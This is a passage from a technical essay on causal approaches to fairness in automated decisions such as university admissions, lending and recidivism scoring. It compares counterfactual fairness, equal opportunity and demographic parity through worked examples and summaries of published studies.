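R = (g − 5d)A + (k + 3d)E + d × noise

For race to have influence only through the courses, g has to be 5d, which is 2.5 when d is 0.5.

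If the model does not receive A, there is no *g*, and the remaining influence is −5d. Changing *k* does not affect it, so the designer can remove it only by setting *d* to zero, which drops the test. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that this also removes influence judged acceptable, since courses no longer affect the score through the mark. With more features, some combination might happen to cancel the unwanted influence, but they find no principled way to construct one.

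A group-blind model could still equalise the average scores by taking 4 points off for every advanced course. Black applicants have one course fewer on average, so this would make up for the 4 points they lose on the test. But each course raises the test mark by 3, which adds only 1.5 points to the score, so taking one would lower an applicant's score by 2.5 points overall. The university would be punishing applicants of both races for preparation that it considers legitimate.

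If the labels come from a prejudiced committee, it is better, as in the bank example, to let the program learn a group term freely and overwrite it after training. Tying *g* to 5d during training would shift some of the prejudice into *k*, just as some would shift into the postcode term in the bank example.

### Which paths to cancel

The two derivations reflect different starting points. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the *skeptic* view, every path from the protected attribute to the decision is a problem unless a resolving variable excuses it. The *benevolent* view allows every path except those through a proxy.

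The example for the skeptic view is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted at a lower rate than men overall because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate. A skeptic can accept the overall gap only by declaring department choice a resolving variable. Whether that is right depends on facts outside the admissions data. Kilbertus notes that some departments may have nurtured a hostile environment for women, in which case women's choice of department would be part of the unfairness.

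The choice of resolving variables also determines which familiar statistical condition the causal condition resembles. Kilbertus and colleagues describe it as a causal analogue of demographic parity when there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds when the only resolving variable is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid.

In the essay-test example, the views lead to these corrections, assuming that the model gives courses no weight of their own:

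| View | Offset | Who receives it | Average gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | Nobody | 4 |
| Benevolent, with names as a proxy | 2 | Anyone with such a name | 3 |
| Skeptic, with courses excused | 2.5 | Every Black applicant | 1.5 |
| Skeptic, with nothing excused | 4 | Every Black applicant | 0 |

The benevolent correction also goes to white applicants with such a name, because markers took points off their essays too. The skeptic's corrections leave out these applicants and give the full amount to Black applicants whose names the markers did not recognise. These corrections are right on average for the group, but they need a further step to be right for each person.

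Institutions often sort variables in a rougher way, using green, yellow and red lists, and reviewers look for features highly correlated with a prohibited basis for decisions, as *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports. Correlation cannot replace the judgement that Kilbertus and colleagues ask for, because advanced courses and names are both correlated with race in the example, but the university wants to keep the influence of courses and cancel that of names.

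### A total of zero can hide two effects

After such a correction, group membership has two opposite effects on the decision. The skeptic who excuses nothing adds 4 points directly, while 4 points are still lost through the test. The total effect is zero, but both effects remain.

Such cancellations also occur without anyone designing them. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, recounts a classic example in which a birth-control pill may directly raise the risk of blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the same risk. A study of the total effect could find no effect even if the pill were dangerous to women who would not have become pregnant without it.

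Pearl defines the direct and indirect effects through hypothetical changes. For sex discrimination in hiring, the *direct effect* is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's, with the men's qualifications unchanged. The *indirect effect* is how much it would change if men had the same qualifications as women but employers still treated them as men. In linear models, the two add up to the total effect.

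Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, extend this to the gaps that people observe in practice, which can have a third source. In their invented example, a company hires people only for their education, and education makes people less religious. Believers are then much less likely to get a job, although religion has no effect on hiring, direct or indirect. The gap arises because education influences both religion and hiring. Zhang and Bareinboim call this a *spurious effect*, and for linear models they prove that

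total gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

For yes-or-no decisions, the direct, indirect and spurious effects do not always simply add up to the total gap, because the effect of changing someone's group can depend on their qualifications. The general formula adds the spurious and indirect effects of moving from the advantaged to the disadvantaged group, then subtracts the direct effect of moving back. In one simulated case, the total gap was 35.2 percentage points, of which 7.5 were direct, 4.6 indirect and 23.1 spurious. A group-blind model, which removes the direct path, would have left a gap of 27.7 points.

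In another of their simulations, the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points in size but offset each other, leaving a gap of less than 1 point, so a check for demographic parity would have found nothing wrong.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, show that one can learn little from the total even when it is not zero. They describe an imaginary lawsuit against a university that admits men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women, and give two causal models that both produce this gap. In the true model, men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, which admit applicants at a rate 70 points higher than other departments, and this accounts for the whole gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In the plaintiffs' model, department makes no difference and the committee favours men by 14 points. Equalising the selection rates would need a correction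 of about the same size under either model, but the committee treats men and women differently only in the plaintiffs' model.

In another example, about hiring, the gap is zero because a spurious effect, which arises because the women who apply are younger, cancels a 14-point indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim think the cancellation may be acceptable if women choose to move to another profession later in their careers, but not if adverse conditions drive them out.

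This matters for methods that aim at equal selection rates. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that if a linear causal model has random coefficients, the most accurate linear predictor with a total gap of zero will almost never have direct, indirect and spurious effects that are all zero. They also tried three correction methods, including reweighing and reject-option classification, on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. All three substantially reduced the total gap between racial groups but did not necessarily eliminate the separate effects. *Fair Clustering* (2023) derives a similar result for programs that sort people into clusters. If a spurious effect is present, forcing the clusters to be racially balanced creates a direct effect of race that offsets it.

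Defenders of corrections don't consider a new direct effect a defect, because it cancels the indirect effect. But a total effect of zero does not show whether the correction cancelled the right thing, since the university that adds 4 points for each Black applicant and the one that subtracts 4 points for each advanced course both reach zero.

Zhang and Bareinboim use their formula to define when a correction goes too far. They call a policy "narrowly tailored", a phrase from American constitutional law, if its direct advantage for the disadvantaged group lies between zero and the sum of the remaining indirect and spurious effects. Increasing the advantage narrows the gap until it reaches that limit, after which a gap opens in the other direction. In the essay-test example the limit is 4 points, so offsets of 2.5 and 4 both qualify and an offset of 5 does not. The test can't determine which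 of the two qualifying offsets is right, because that depends on whether the university excuses the effect of advanced courses.

A designer can estimate the separate effects from ordinary records if the causal graph is correct and no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables. Plečko and Bareinboim did this for the pay of US government employees, where men earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. They estimated a direct effect of about $10,000 and an indirect effect, through family status, education and type of work, of about $5,000. A smaller spurious effect reduced the gap. In a well-known set of census income records, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) attributes about 16 points of a 19-point gap between men and women to the direct effect of gender.

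"Direct" in these results means only that the influence does not pass through any feature in the graph. An employer's prejudice would count as direct, but so would the effect of an unrecorded difference in working hours.

### The premises of the argument

The case for cancelling indirect bias with a direct use of group membership depends on seven claims:

1. Group membership, or a proxy for it, affects a feature that the model uses, and the designer has drawn the causal graph correctly, which data alone cannot generally confirm.
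2. The designer has correctly judged which paths are acceptable and which are not.
3. The designer knows how much the unacceptable paths change the feature. The average difference between groups does not show this, because it can include acceptable paths and spurious effects.
4. The effect has a form that a separate term can undo, such as the same number of points for every member of the group.
5. The model receives an accurate record of each applicant's group membership, or of the proxy, when it makes the decision.
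6. The weights on the other features reflect their real relevance and not prejudice in the labels.
7. What matters is the net influence of group membership on the decision, so that a direct influence is acceptable if it offsets an unfair indirect one.

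## Equal opportunity and affirmative action as two standards

Suppose women score two points lower than men on an admissions test, on average, because they get less coaching. A woman who scores 85 and wants to know how the university would have treated her as a man can compare herself with a man who also scored 85, or with the man she would have been, who would have had the extra coaching and scored about 87. Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, turn each comparison into a standard of fairness and give an algorithm that adjusts an ordinary classifier to meet either one.

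### The two definitions

As before, A is an applicant's group, X is the record (here a test score) and R is the decision. R(a, x) stands for the decision the applicant would get with group a and record x. A decision meets the *equal-opportunity standard* if, for every applicant and every other group a′,

Pr(R(a, x) = r | A = a, X = x) = Pr(R(a′, x) = r | A = a, X = x)

Under equal opportunity, changing an applicant's group while holding the record fixed does not change the chance of any decision. Hardt and colleagues use the same name for a different condition, which compares error rates.

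The *affirmative-action standard* lets the record change along with the group. If X(a′) is the record the same applicant would have had in group a′, the condition is

Pr(R(a, X(a)) = r | A = a, X = x) = Pr(R(a′, X(a′)) = r | A = a, X = x)

An applicant must have the same chance of admission as they would have had if they had belonged to another group and had the record that would have resulted. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues had already proposed this condition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) and called it counterfactual fairness. Wang and colleagues also use that name in a later version of their own paper, *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), and call the other standard "equal counterfactual opportunity".

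The equal-opportunity standard concerns only the direct path from group membership to the decision. Wang and colleagues prove that, in their causal graph, a decision meets the standard exactly when that path is absent. Every group-blind model therefore meets the standard, including the bank's model that used postcodes and approved 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants.

The affirmative-action standard also covers the indirect paths, so meeting it usually takes a group-conscious correction. It is also stricter than requiring an average total effect of zero, which Kusner and colleagues point out is compatible with strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half.

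An ordinary regression that includes the protected attribute sometimes meets the affirmative-action standard. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them. A linear regression on both colour and race gives race a coefficient that exactly offsets its effect on colour, which leaves a prediction based on aggressiveness. This works because race does not affect the label, accidents. In another of their examples, discrimination also affects the label (graduates' later success), and the same kind of regression fails the standard.

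### Averaging over the groups

Wang and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with 5,000 simulated applicants, about half of them women. Women's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Men's scores are two points higher, with a maximum of 100. A biased committee admits each applicant with probability

σ(−1 + 2x + m)

where x is the score divided by 100, m is 1 for men and 0 for women, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A model trained on the committee's decisions learns nearly the same formula. It gives a woman who scored 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score an 84% chance.

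To meet the equal-opportunity standard, the algorithm averages this model, f, over the groups, weighting each by its share p(a) of all applicants:

f_EO(x) = Σ p(a) f(a, x)

Both applicants then get the same prediction. With equal numbers of women and men, the average of 0.67 and 0.84 is 0.755. The paper reports 0.77 for both without explaining the difference, but the standard only requires the two predictions to be equal.

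Averaging over the protected attribute has an advantage over leaving it out. In the bank example, averaging over race gives everyone a score of 45%, while the group-blind model gives 54% in North and 36% in South. Both models meet the equal-opportunity standard, but only the averaged one avoids giving people higher scores for living in a mostly white area.

Wang and colleagues also claim that averaging is the most accurate way to meet the standard. Their proof weights each group by its share of all applicants, which assumes that sex and test score are unrelated. Among real applicants, the single prediction closest to the original model weights each group by its share of the applicants with that record, and a group-blind model learns roughly this prediction. In the bank's data, predictions of 54% and 36% fit the officers' decisions better than 45% everywhere. The better argument for averaging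 is that it avoids the proxy.

Averaging does not change the indirect effect. *CAFP* (2026) also averages a model's predictions over the values of the protected attribute. It guarantees demographic parity only when group membership is independent of the features and the groups are equally large. Otherwise, it typically narrows the gap without closing it.

### Inferring the record an applicant would have had

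The affirmative-action prediction requires an estimate of each applicant's score in the other group. Kusner and colleagues describe the inference in three steps, taken from Judea Pearl's work on causality. For the woman who scored 85, they are:

1. *Abduction* infers her unobserved background factors from what the university knows about her. Women average about 50, so she is 35 points above the average for her sex.
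2. *Action* changes her sex in the causal model and leaves those background factors alone.
3. *Prediction* computes the new score. Men average about 52, so as a man she would have scored 52 + 35 = 87.

The algorithm then takes the equal-opportunity prediction at each score the applicant would have had and averages the results:

f_AA(a, x) = Σ p(a′) f_EO(x + g(a′) − g(a))

Here g(a) is the average score in group a. The woman's prediction is the average of the predictions for scores of 85 and 87. The man who scored 85 would have scored 83 as a woman, so his prediction is the average of those for 83 and 85. The formula meets the standard because the woman would have scored 87 as a man and would have received the same prediction.

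Wang and colleagues print these probabilities of admission:

| Applicant | Score | Ordinary model | Equal opportunity | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 85 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Man | 85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Woman | 65 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The simulation's formula, applied directly, gives smaller figures for the two applicants who scored 85. Both get 0.757 under equal opportunity, while under affirmative action the woman gets 0.760 and the man 0.753. With either set of figures, nearly all of the woman's gain comes from removing the committee's prejudice, and correcting for the two missing points on the test adds less than a percentage point.

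Wang and colleagues prove that the affirmative-action correction leaves the overall admission rate unchanged. If the equal-opportunity prediction admits 20% of applicants, so does the corrected one. This is useful for a university with a fixed number of places. They also describe the correction as the smallest change that meets the standard, but they measure size by comparing only the overall distribution of decisions, so a lottery that admitted 20% of applicants would do equally well.

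Abduction gives a single answer only if the record and the group together determine the background factors. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) explicitly assumes this. The assumption fails even in the simulation for a man with the maximum score of 100, who could have scored anything from 98 to 100 as a woman.

When an applicant's file contains more information, abduction can make the correction more personal. In the essay-test example, Black applicants lose 8 marks on average, but those without a name that lowers their mark lose 6. Such a name lowers the mark by another 4, and 25% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants have one. Assuming that nobody would have such a name only as a white person, a third of the Black applicants who have one would have had it even if they were white. Their average loss is therefore about 8.7 marks.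 Adding 8 to every Black applicant's mark gives some of them too much and others too little.

The inference can also go wrong because of who is in the data. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic in which a disability halves the time people can study. Disabled people who still manage to apply to law school are probably exceptional, but an average member of this group is zero points above the group's average, so the three steps would predict an average result without the disability too. Silva, one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies that the causal model can include the assumption that nobody would score lower without the disability. A disabled applicant would then never rank below another applicant with the same score, though the assumption doesn't determine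 how large the correction should be.

### Results on income, recidivism and credit data

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three public datasets, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, what risk score the COMPAS tool gave defendants, and whether borrowers had good credit. The protected attributes were gender and race in the first two datasets, and gender and marital status in the third. Each gap below is the average prediction for people as members of the advantaged group minus the average prediction for the same people as members of the disadvantaged group, multiplied by 100. A higher prediction score is better.

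| Data | Prediction | Gap, record fixed | Gap, record changes | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Ordinary | 2.5 | 16.2 | 78.6 |
| | Equal opportunity | 0 | 14.1 | 77.4 |
| | Affirmative action | −9.1 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Recidivism | Ordinary | −68.1 | −104.9 | 28.0 |
| | Equal opportunity | 0 | −36.8 | 25.6 |
| | Affirmative action | −41.2 | 0 | 22.7 |
| Credit | Ordinary | −5.4 | −3.9 | 64.7 |
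| | Equal opportunity | 0 | 1.5 | 64.5 |
| | Affirmative action | −1.3 | 0 | 64.3 |

On the income data, most of the disadvantage acts through features such as education and marital status, so the equal-opportunity prediction leaves most of the gap. The affirmative-action prediction closes it by giving a member of the disadvantaged group a 9.1-point advantage over someone from the other group with the same record. This brings the distributions of predictions for men and women close together and lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points compared with the equal-opportunity prediction. A group-blind model was about as accurate as the equal-opportunity prediction, with an accuracy of 77.3.

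A negative gap on the recidivism data means the disadvantaged group gets higher risk scores. The affirmative-action correction should therefore produce a positive gap when the record is held fixed, to offset the harm that comes through the record. The printed −41.2 has the opposite sign, which may be an error. The credit dataset has only 1,000 people, a quarter of them held back for testing, so differences of a point or less mean little.

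Wang and colleagues also compared their affirmative-action prediction with Kusner and colleagues' method, which computes how far each person is above or below the group average and trains a new model on those differences. That method scored 75.1 on income and 63.5 on credit, a little worse than Wang and colleagues' 77.1 and 64.3. The results on recidivism were identical, as expected, because the two methods make the same predictions when the model is linear.

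The zeros in the table follow from the method, because Wang and colleagues used the same causal model to make the corrections and to measure the gaps. The tests show how much each standard reduces agreement with the original labels, but they can't establish whether the inferred records are right.

Kusner and colleagues also found a modest drop in accuracy in data on 21,790 American law students. Models predicting first-year grades had a typical error of 0.873 with race and sex included and 0.894 without them. Two models that met the affirmative-action standard had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. Kusner and colleagues think the grades are themselves biased by race and sex, so not all of the added error is a loss.

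### When one decision can meet both standards

A decision can meet both standards, although Wang and colleagues state that it cannot. A lottery does, because it ignores both the group and the record. So does any rule that uses only features unaffected by group membership. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) adds age to an admissions example and assumes that age has no causal connection with race. A university that selected by age alone would then satisfy both standards, although few people would want it to choose students that way.

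The two standards conflict only if group membership changes an applicant's record and the decision responds to that change. A decision that meets the equal-opportunity standard depends only on the record, so a conflict requires that the applicant's inferred record in the other group would give a different chance of admission. Kusner and colleagues say that this happens with any rule that uses only a feature the group always alters, unless the rule treats everyone the same. This claim has unusual exceptions. For example, if scores are whole numbers and being a woman always lowers a score by exactly two points, a university that admitted everyone with an odd score would meet both standards. A realistic rule favours higher scores, so the two points would change some applicants' chances.

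The conflict also disappears if the university regards the effect of sex on test scores as legitimate. Wang and colleagues note that their algorithm can correct some features and not others, such as test scores but not applicants' interests. If the university regards every indirect path as legitimate, only the direct path needs to be removed, and the equal-opportunity prediction removes it.

### Whether the affirmative-action standard is demographic parity

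If equal selection rates were enough to meet the affirmative-action standard, a designer could do without the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two conditions are nearly equivalent. Their argument has two halves:

- A decision that meets the affirmative-action standard depends, in effect, only on background factors such as talent. If those factors are independent of group membership, the decisions have the same distribution in every group.
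- Conversely, take any prediction with the same distribution in every group and call the prediction itself the background factor. A model that simply returns this factor gives the same answer whatever group one imagines for the person, so it meets the standard.

A much simpler method, also tested on the law-school data, ranks people within their own group and gives each the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. For example, a woman at the 90th percentile of women gets the prediction at the 90th percentile of everyone. Its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for a causal model that infers each student's underlying knowledge, and both achieved demographic parity.

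Silva accepts the first half only when the university excuses no path and nothing outside the model influences both the group and the record. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for the Berkeley example under such conditions. If the university excuses some paths, a decision can be fair to each applicant even though selection rates differ. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a more limited link for models in which chance events, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, can turn out differently in the imagined world. In these models, the affirmative-action standard amounts to demographic parity among people with the same underlying trait, as inferred from their group and record.

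Silva rejects the second half, because calling a prediction a background factor does not make it a cause of anyone's record. For example, suppose men's and women's test scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, and a university ranks applicants within each sex. In one possible world, every woman would score exactly two points higher as a man. Her rank would stay the same, so the university meets the affirmative-action standard. In another, the correlation between a woman's score and the score she would get as a man is only 0.5. Women who score 10 points above the women's mean would then, as men, score on average only 5 points above the men's mean, and would often get a different decision. The two worlds produce identical data, because nobody takes the test as both a woman and a man.

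Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a setting in which the designer may choose the causal model. In that setting their result is correct, but it shows only that the prediction is fair under some causal model. This offers little reassurance to an applicant, who wants to know what would have happened in the actual world. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) nevertheless adopts the stronger reading, treating the equivalence as established and rejecting counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

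The dispute affects who gets the places. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a university can achieve demographic parity by admitting only women who faced fewer barriers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of the women missed out on coaching because of their sex, which cost them 10 points each. The men and the coached women average 60, the other women average 50, and the standard deviation is 10 in each group. To admit 20 men and 20 women, the university can set a cutoff of 68.4 for men and 64.5 for women. About 16 of the 20 women will have had coaching. If the files show who had coaching, the university can instead add 10 points for the women who did not, and use a cutoff of 68.4 for everyone. It will again admit 20 women, about 10 from each half.

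Rosenblatt and Witter would object that the second procedure changes the order of people within a group. They think a fair method should preserve the original order for transparency, and they criticise the causal methods for reshuffling a sample of 40 Black men in the law-school data. But when bias has lowered some members' scores more than others', the original order reflects that bias. A woman who scored 60 without coaching but would have scored 70 with it should rank above a coached woman who scored 65.

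Demographic parity is still useful as a check on the causal model. If no path is excused and the model's background factors are independent of group membership, its corrected predictions should have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter applied this test to the method that subtracts group averages, and the predictions failed (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Subtracting averages aligns the centers of the distributions but not their spreads, so the assumption that group membership only shifts everyone's scores by a fixed amount did not fit the law students' records.

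## Objections to the premises of the causal argument

The essay-test example supplied the equations, but a real university would have to work them out from its records alone. It would also have to decide which effects to cancel and trust that cancelling them leads to better admissions. Critics have attacked each of these steps.

### Finding the right causal graph

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the data alone generally cannot show whether the most accurate score has unresolved discrimination, meaning that group membership influences the score along a causal path that no resolving variable blocks. The proof reuses Hardt and colleagues' two imaginary populations, which have identical records but different causal structures. In a lending version of the example, each population has two groups of equal size, A and B, and the lender records two features.

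- In one population, group membership affects feature 1, and feature 1 alone determines a person's chance of repaying.
- In the other, group membership affects repayment by routes the lender does not record, so 88% of group A repay and 12% of group B. Feature 2 is a noisy sign of who repays. Feature 1 is just feature 2 with a point added for group A and a point taken off for group B.

In both populations, the most accurate score ranks people by feature 1. In the population where feature 1 determines repayment, this score is acceptable if the lender accepts feature 1 as a resolving variable. In the other population, ranking people by feature 1 amounts to ranking them by feature 2 with a bonus for group A.

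The match occurs only if two influences of group membership happen to balance exactly. Methods that assume such coincidences don't occur can recover part of a causal graph from data. But Kilbertus and colleagues point out that exact balances arise naturally when people design predictors, and a group-conscious correction is meant to produce one.

Different causal graphs can fit the same data without any coincidence. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hiring example, education makes people less religious, so the hiring gap between believers and others is spurious. If religion instead discouraged people from getting an education, the data could be the same, but the gap would be an indirect effect of religion, which an employer might want to cancel.

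The graph also determines which statistic a designer should check, so a designer with the wrong graph would check the wrong statistic. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider a court that predicts reoffending. If race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one, a prediction meets the affirmative-action standard exactly when it satisfies demographic parity. If race and the label are associated because of how people were selected into the dataset, the matching condition is equalized odds or equal reliability of the predictions, depending on how the selection worked.

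Even with a correct causal graph, analysts must still estimate the strength of each effect. In the essay-test example, subtracting the average mark for each kind of name overcorrects, the mistake that Kilbertus and colleagues warn against. Comparing applicants of the same race solves the problem, unless an unrecorded factor such as family income also affects both names and marks.

One reply is *sensitivity analysis*, in which the designer works out how much a hidden influence could change the answer. Suppose that among applicants of the same race, those with a certain kind of name score 4 points lower. If poverty is 20 percentage points more common among them and lowers marks by 5 points, it accounts for 0.2 × 5 = 1 point of the gap, which leaves 3 for the name. If the university is confident that the difference in poverty rates is between 0 and 30 percentage points and that poverty lowers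 marks by at most 6 points, the name accounts for between 2.2 and 4 points. With a weight of 0.5 on the mark, the offset should be between 1.1 and 2.

*Bounds* require no guess about the hidden influence, because the designer calculates the full range of answers that the records allow. Suppose half the candidates have such a name, and 40% of them pass, compared with 60% of the others. Nobody knows how either group would have done in the other's place. If everyone had such a name, the pass rate could therefore be anything from 20% to 70%, and if nobody had one, it could be anything from 30% to 80%. The name might lower the pass rate by as much as 60 points or raise it by as much as 40. Even if the designer assumes that such a name never helps anyone, the effect could still be anything from zero to a loss of 60 points.

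Silva would like more work on bounds. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists papers that apply sensitivity analysis and bounds to the affirmative-action standard. These methods show the uncertainty, but the range they produce can be too wide for a university to act on.

Experiments are more informative, but only some are possible. A university can test how names affect marks, but it cannot go back and randomly assign applicants to better-funded schools. Corrections for a proxy such as a name can therefore be based on better evidence than corrections for all the effects of race on an applicant's record.

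The measured gap between groups also depends on who applies. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that selection into the data causes problems for various causal fairness methods. If worse schooling lowers Black pupils' scores by 8 points on average but also discourages the weaker ones from applying, the gap among applicants might be only 5 points, and an offset based on that gap would be too small.

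### Deciding which paths are unfair

In 1973, Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. But some departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. One large department admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants. Another admitted 7% of 341 women and 6% of 373 men. Many people conclude that department choice explains the overall gap and that the committees did nothing wrong.

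In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for its better-paid jobs. Black workers were less likely to have a diploma, and the company had not shown that the jobs called for one.

In both the Berkeley and Duke Power cases, group membership affects an intermediate variable (department or diploma), which affects the decision. People excuse this path at Berkeley, but the Court refused to excuse it at Duke Power, so the causal graph they share cannot explain the different judgments. The judgment depends on whether the university or employer has a good reason to use the variable, and on how people came to differ on it.

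A single feature can also carry both kinds of influence. Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe an admissions committee that sees only race and a test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect the score both by preparing students for college and by giving them access to test coaching. If the committee wants to accept the first influence and reject the second, it has to estimate the two paths separately, because labelling the whole test score "fair" or "unfair" would treat both the same way.

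Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, translate the legal idea of *business necessity* into causal terms. Under this idea, a practice that burdens one group can be lawful if the business needs it. In their procedure, the user divides the gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects and says which ones business necessity excuses. Unexcused effects must be zero in the model's predictions, and excused effects must be the same size as in the real outcome.

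Earlier methods put no limit on the excused effects. With a limit, if differences in advanced courses account for a 4-point gap in graduation rates and the university excuses courses, its predictions may differ by 4 points because of courses, but not by 10. Excusing nothing leads to demographic parity, while excusing everything leads to *predictive parity*, in which people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group.

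Plečko and Bareinboim apply the procedure to COMPAS risk predictions from Broward County, Florida. They imagine a court that excuses differences due to age and gender, which count as spurious effects here, but not race's direct effect or race's effect through criminal record. The table shows how many percentage points each effect adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants.

| Effect | Actual reoffending | COMPAS prediction | Corrected prediction |
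|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect, through criminal record | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious, through age and gender | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The first two effects should be zero, but in COMPAS they are not. The corrected prediction meets the requirements for all three effects, within the margin of error. When Plečko and Bareinboim excused more effects, the predictions became more accurate and moved further from demographic parity.

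They acknowledge that their choice of what to excuse was arbitrary, and leave such choices to the law and social consensus. The procedure makes each side of the disagreement about Berkeley specify which effect it excuses, but doesn't resolve the disagreement. The procedure also inherits any bias in the outcome. If the police arrest non-white people more readily for the same conduct, some of the 5.1 points reflects policing, and a court that excused criminal record would require the model to reproduce that bias.

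### Treating race as a cause

The equation X = 70 − 6A − 4P + noise treats race and names as separate causes of marks. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object that race is not a trait that could have been different while everything else about a person stayed the same.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) traces the objection to *modularity*, the requirement that one can change each variable in a causal model without thereby changing the others. For example, if a bird pecks at red things, one can paint a red ball blue without doing anything to the bird, and then see whether the bird still pecks. But one cannot change a crimson ball from red to blue and keep it crimson, because crimson is a shade of red.

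Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race is related to names, education and social position much as red is related to crimson. On their view, these things are part of what race is in a society, so they cannot also be its effects. If that is right, it makes no sense to say that race lowers Black applicants' scores by 2 points through their names and 6 points by other routes. It would also be impossible to compare a Black graduate of Howard University with an otherwise identical white one, because attending a historically Black university means something different for a white student.

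"The same person, but white" could also describe several people. Anthis and Veitch illustrate this with Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant. They ask whether the white Bob would have white parents, whether those parents would also have had white parents, and whether he would have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood. In the essay-test example, an applicant gains 2 points on average if only the name changes and 8 if the schooling changes too, so the size of the offset depends on which version is chosen.

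Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that treating race as an attribute of individuals plays down the institutions and social processes that produce racial inequality.

The most common reply is to study how people perceive race. A decision-maker reacts to a name or a face, and a researcher can change those. In one experiment, employers received CVs with randomly assigned names, and white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Kilbertus and colleagues take a similar approach by intervening on proxies. To justify giving back the 4 points that markers take off for a name, a university needs to know only how the name affects the mark, which it can find out without settling what race is.

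This reply does not cover the 6 points lost in other ways, such as through worse-funded schools. No marker's perception caused that loss, and correcting for it requires comparing the applicant with someone who had a different upbringing. Another proposal treats race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, each of which might cause worse treatment. Researchers can then study each one separately, but *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* notes that it becomes unclear what it would mean to change a person's race as a whole.

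Mossé and colleagues think these replies concede too much. They propose keeping race in the model but at a coarser level of description than its components, just as "red" describes a ball more coarsely than "crimson" does. On their account, race causes worse treatment if changing some of its components, in a way that amounts to a change of race, changes the treatment. We should then expect that nobody can change race while keeping all its components fixed.

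Their model requires *causal consistency*, which means that all the detailed changes that amount to the same change of race should have the same effect. The bird meets this condition for colour because it pecks at every shade of red. The essay markers do not meet it for race, because the size of the penalty also depends on the applicant's name. Compared with a white applicant whose name they do not mark down, a Black applicant loses 10 points if they mark down the name and 6 if they do not.

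Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, in which nearly all the individual effects are close to their average. They also accept that people can disagree about which components belong to race, and that this can change whether they conclude that discrimination occurred. Their proposal answers the objection that race cannot appear in a causal model at all, but it does not determine which hypothetical white applicant a university should use for comparison.

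### Uneven losses within a group

Suppose two Black applicants apply to a university that admits everyone with a mark of at least 70. The first went to a good school, had a fair marker and lost no points to bias. The second lost 16 points. The average loss is 8 points, so the university adds 8 to both marks.

| Applicant | Mark without bias | Points lost | Actual mark | Corrected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
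| First | 66 | 0 | 66 | 74 |
| Second | 74 | 16 | 58 | 66 |

Without bias, the university would have admitted only the second applicant. With the correction, it admits the right number of Black applicants, but it admits only the first applicant instead of the second.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Suppose there are 1,000 Black applicants whose marks without bias would follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. With a cutoff of 80, about 159 of them deserve a place. Suppose also that half of the applicants lost 16 points to bias, whatever their ability, and the other half lost nothing.

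| Offset | Admitted, no loss | Admitted, lost 16 | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 2 | 0 | 77 |
| 4.8 | 151 | 9 | 71 | 71 |
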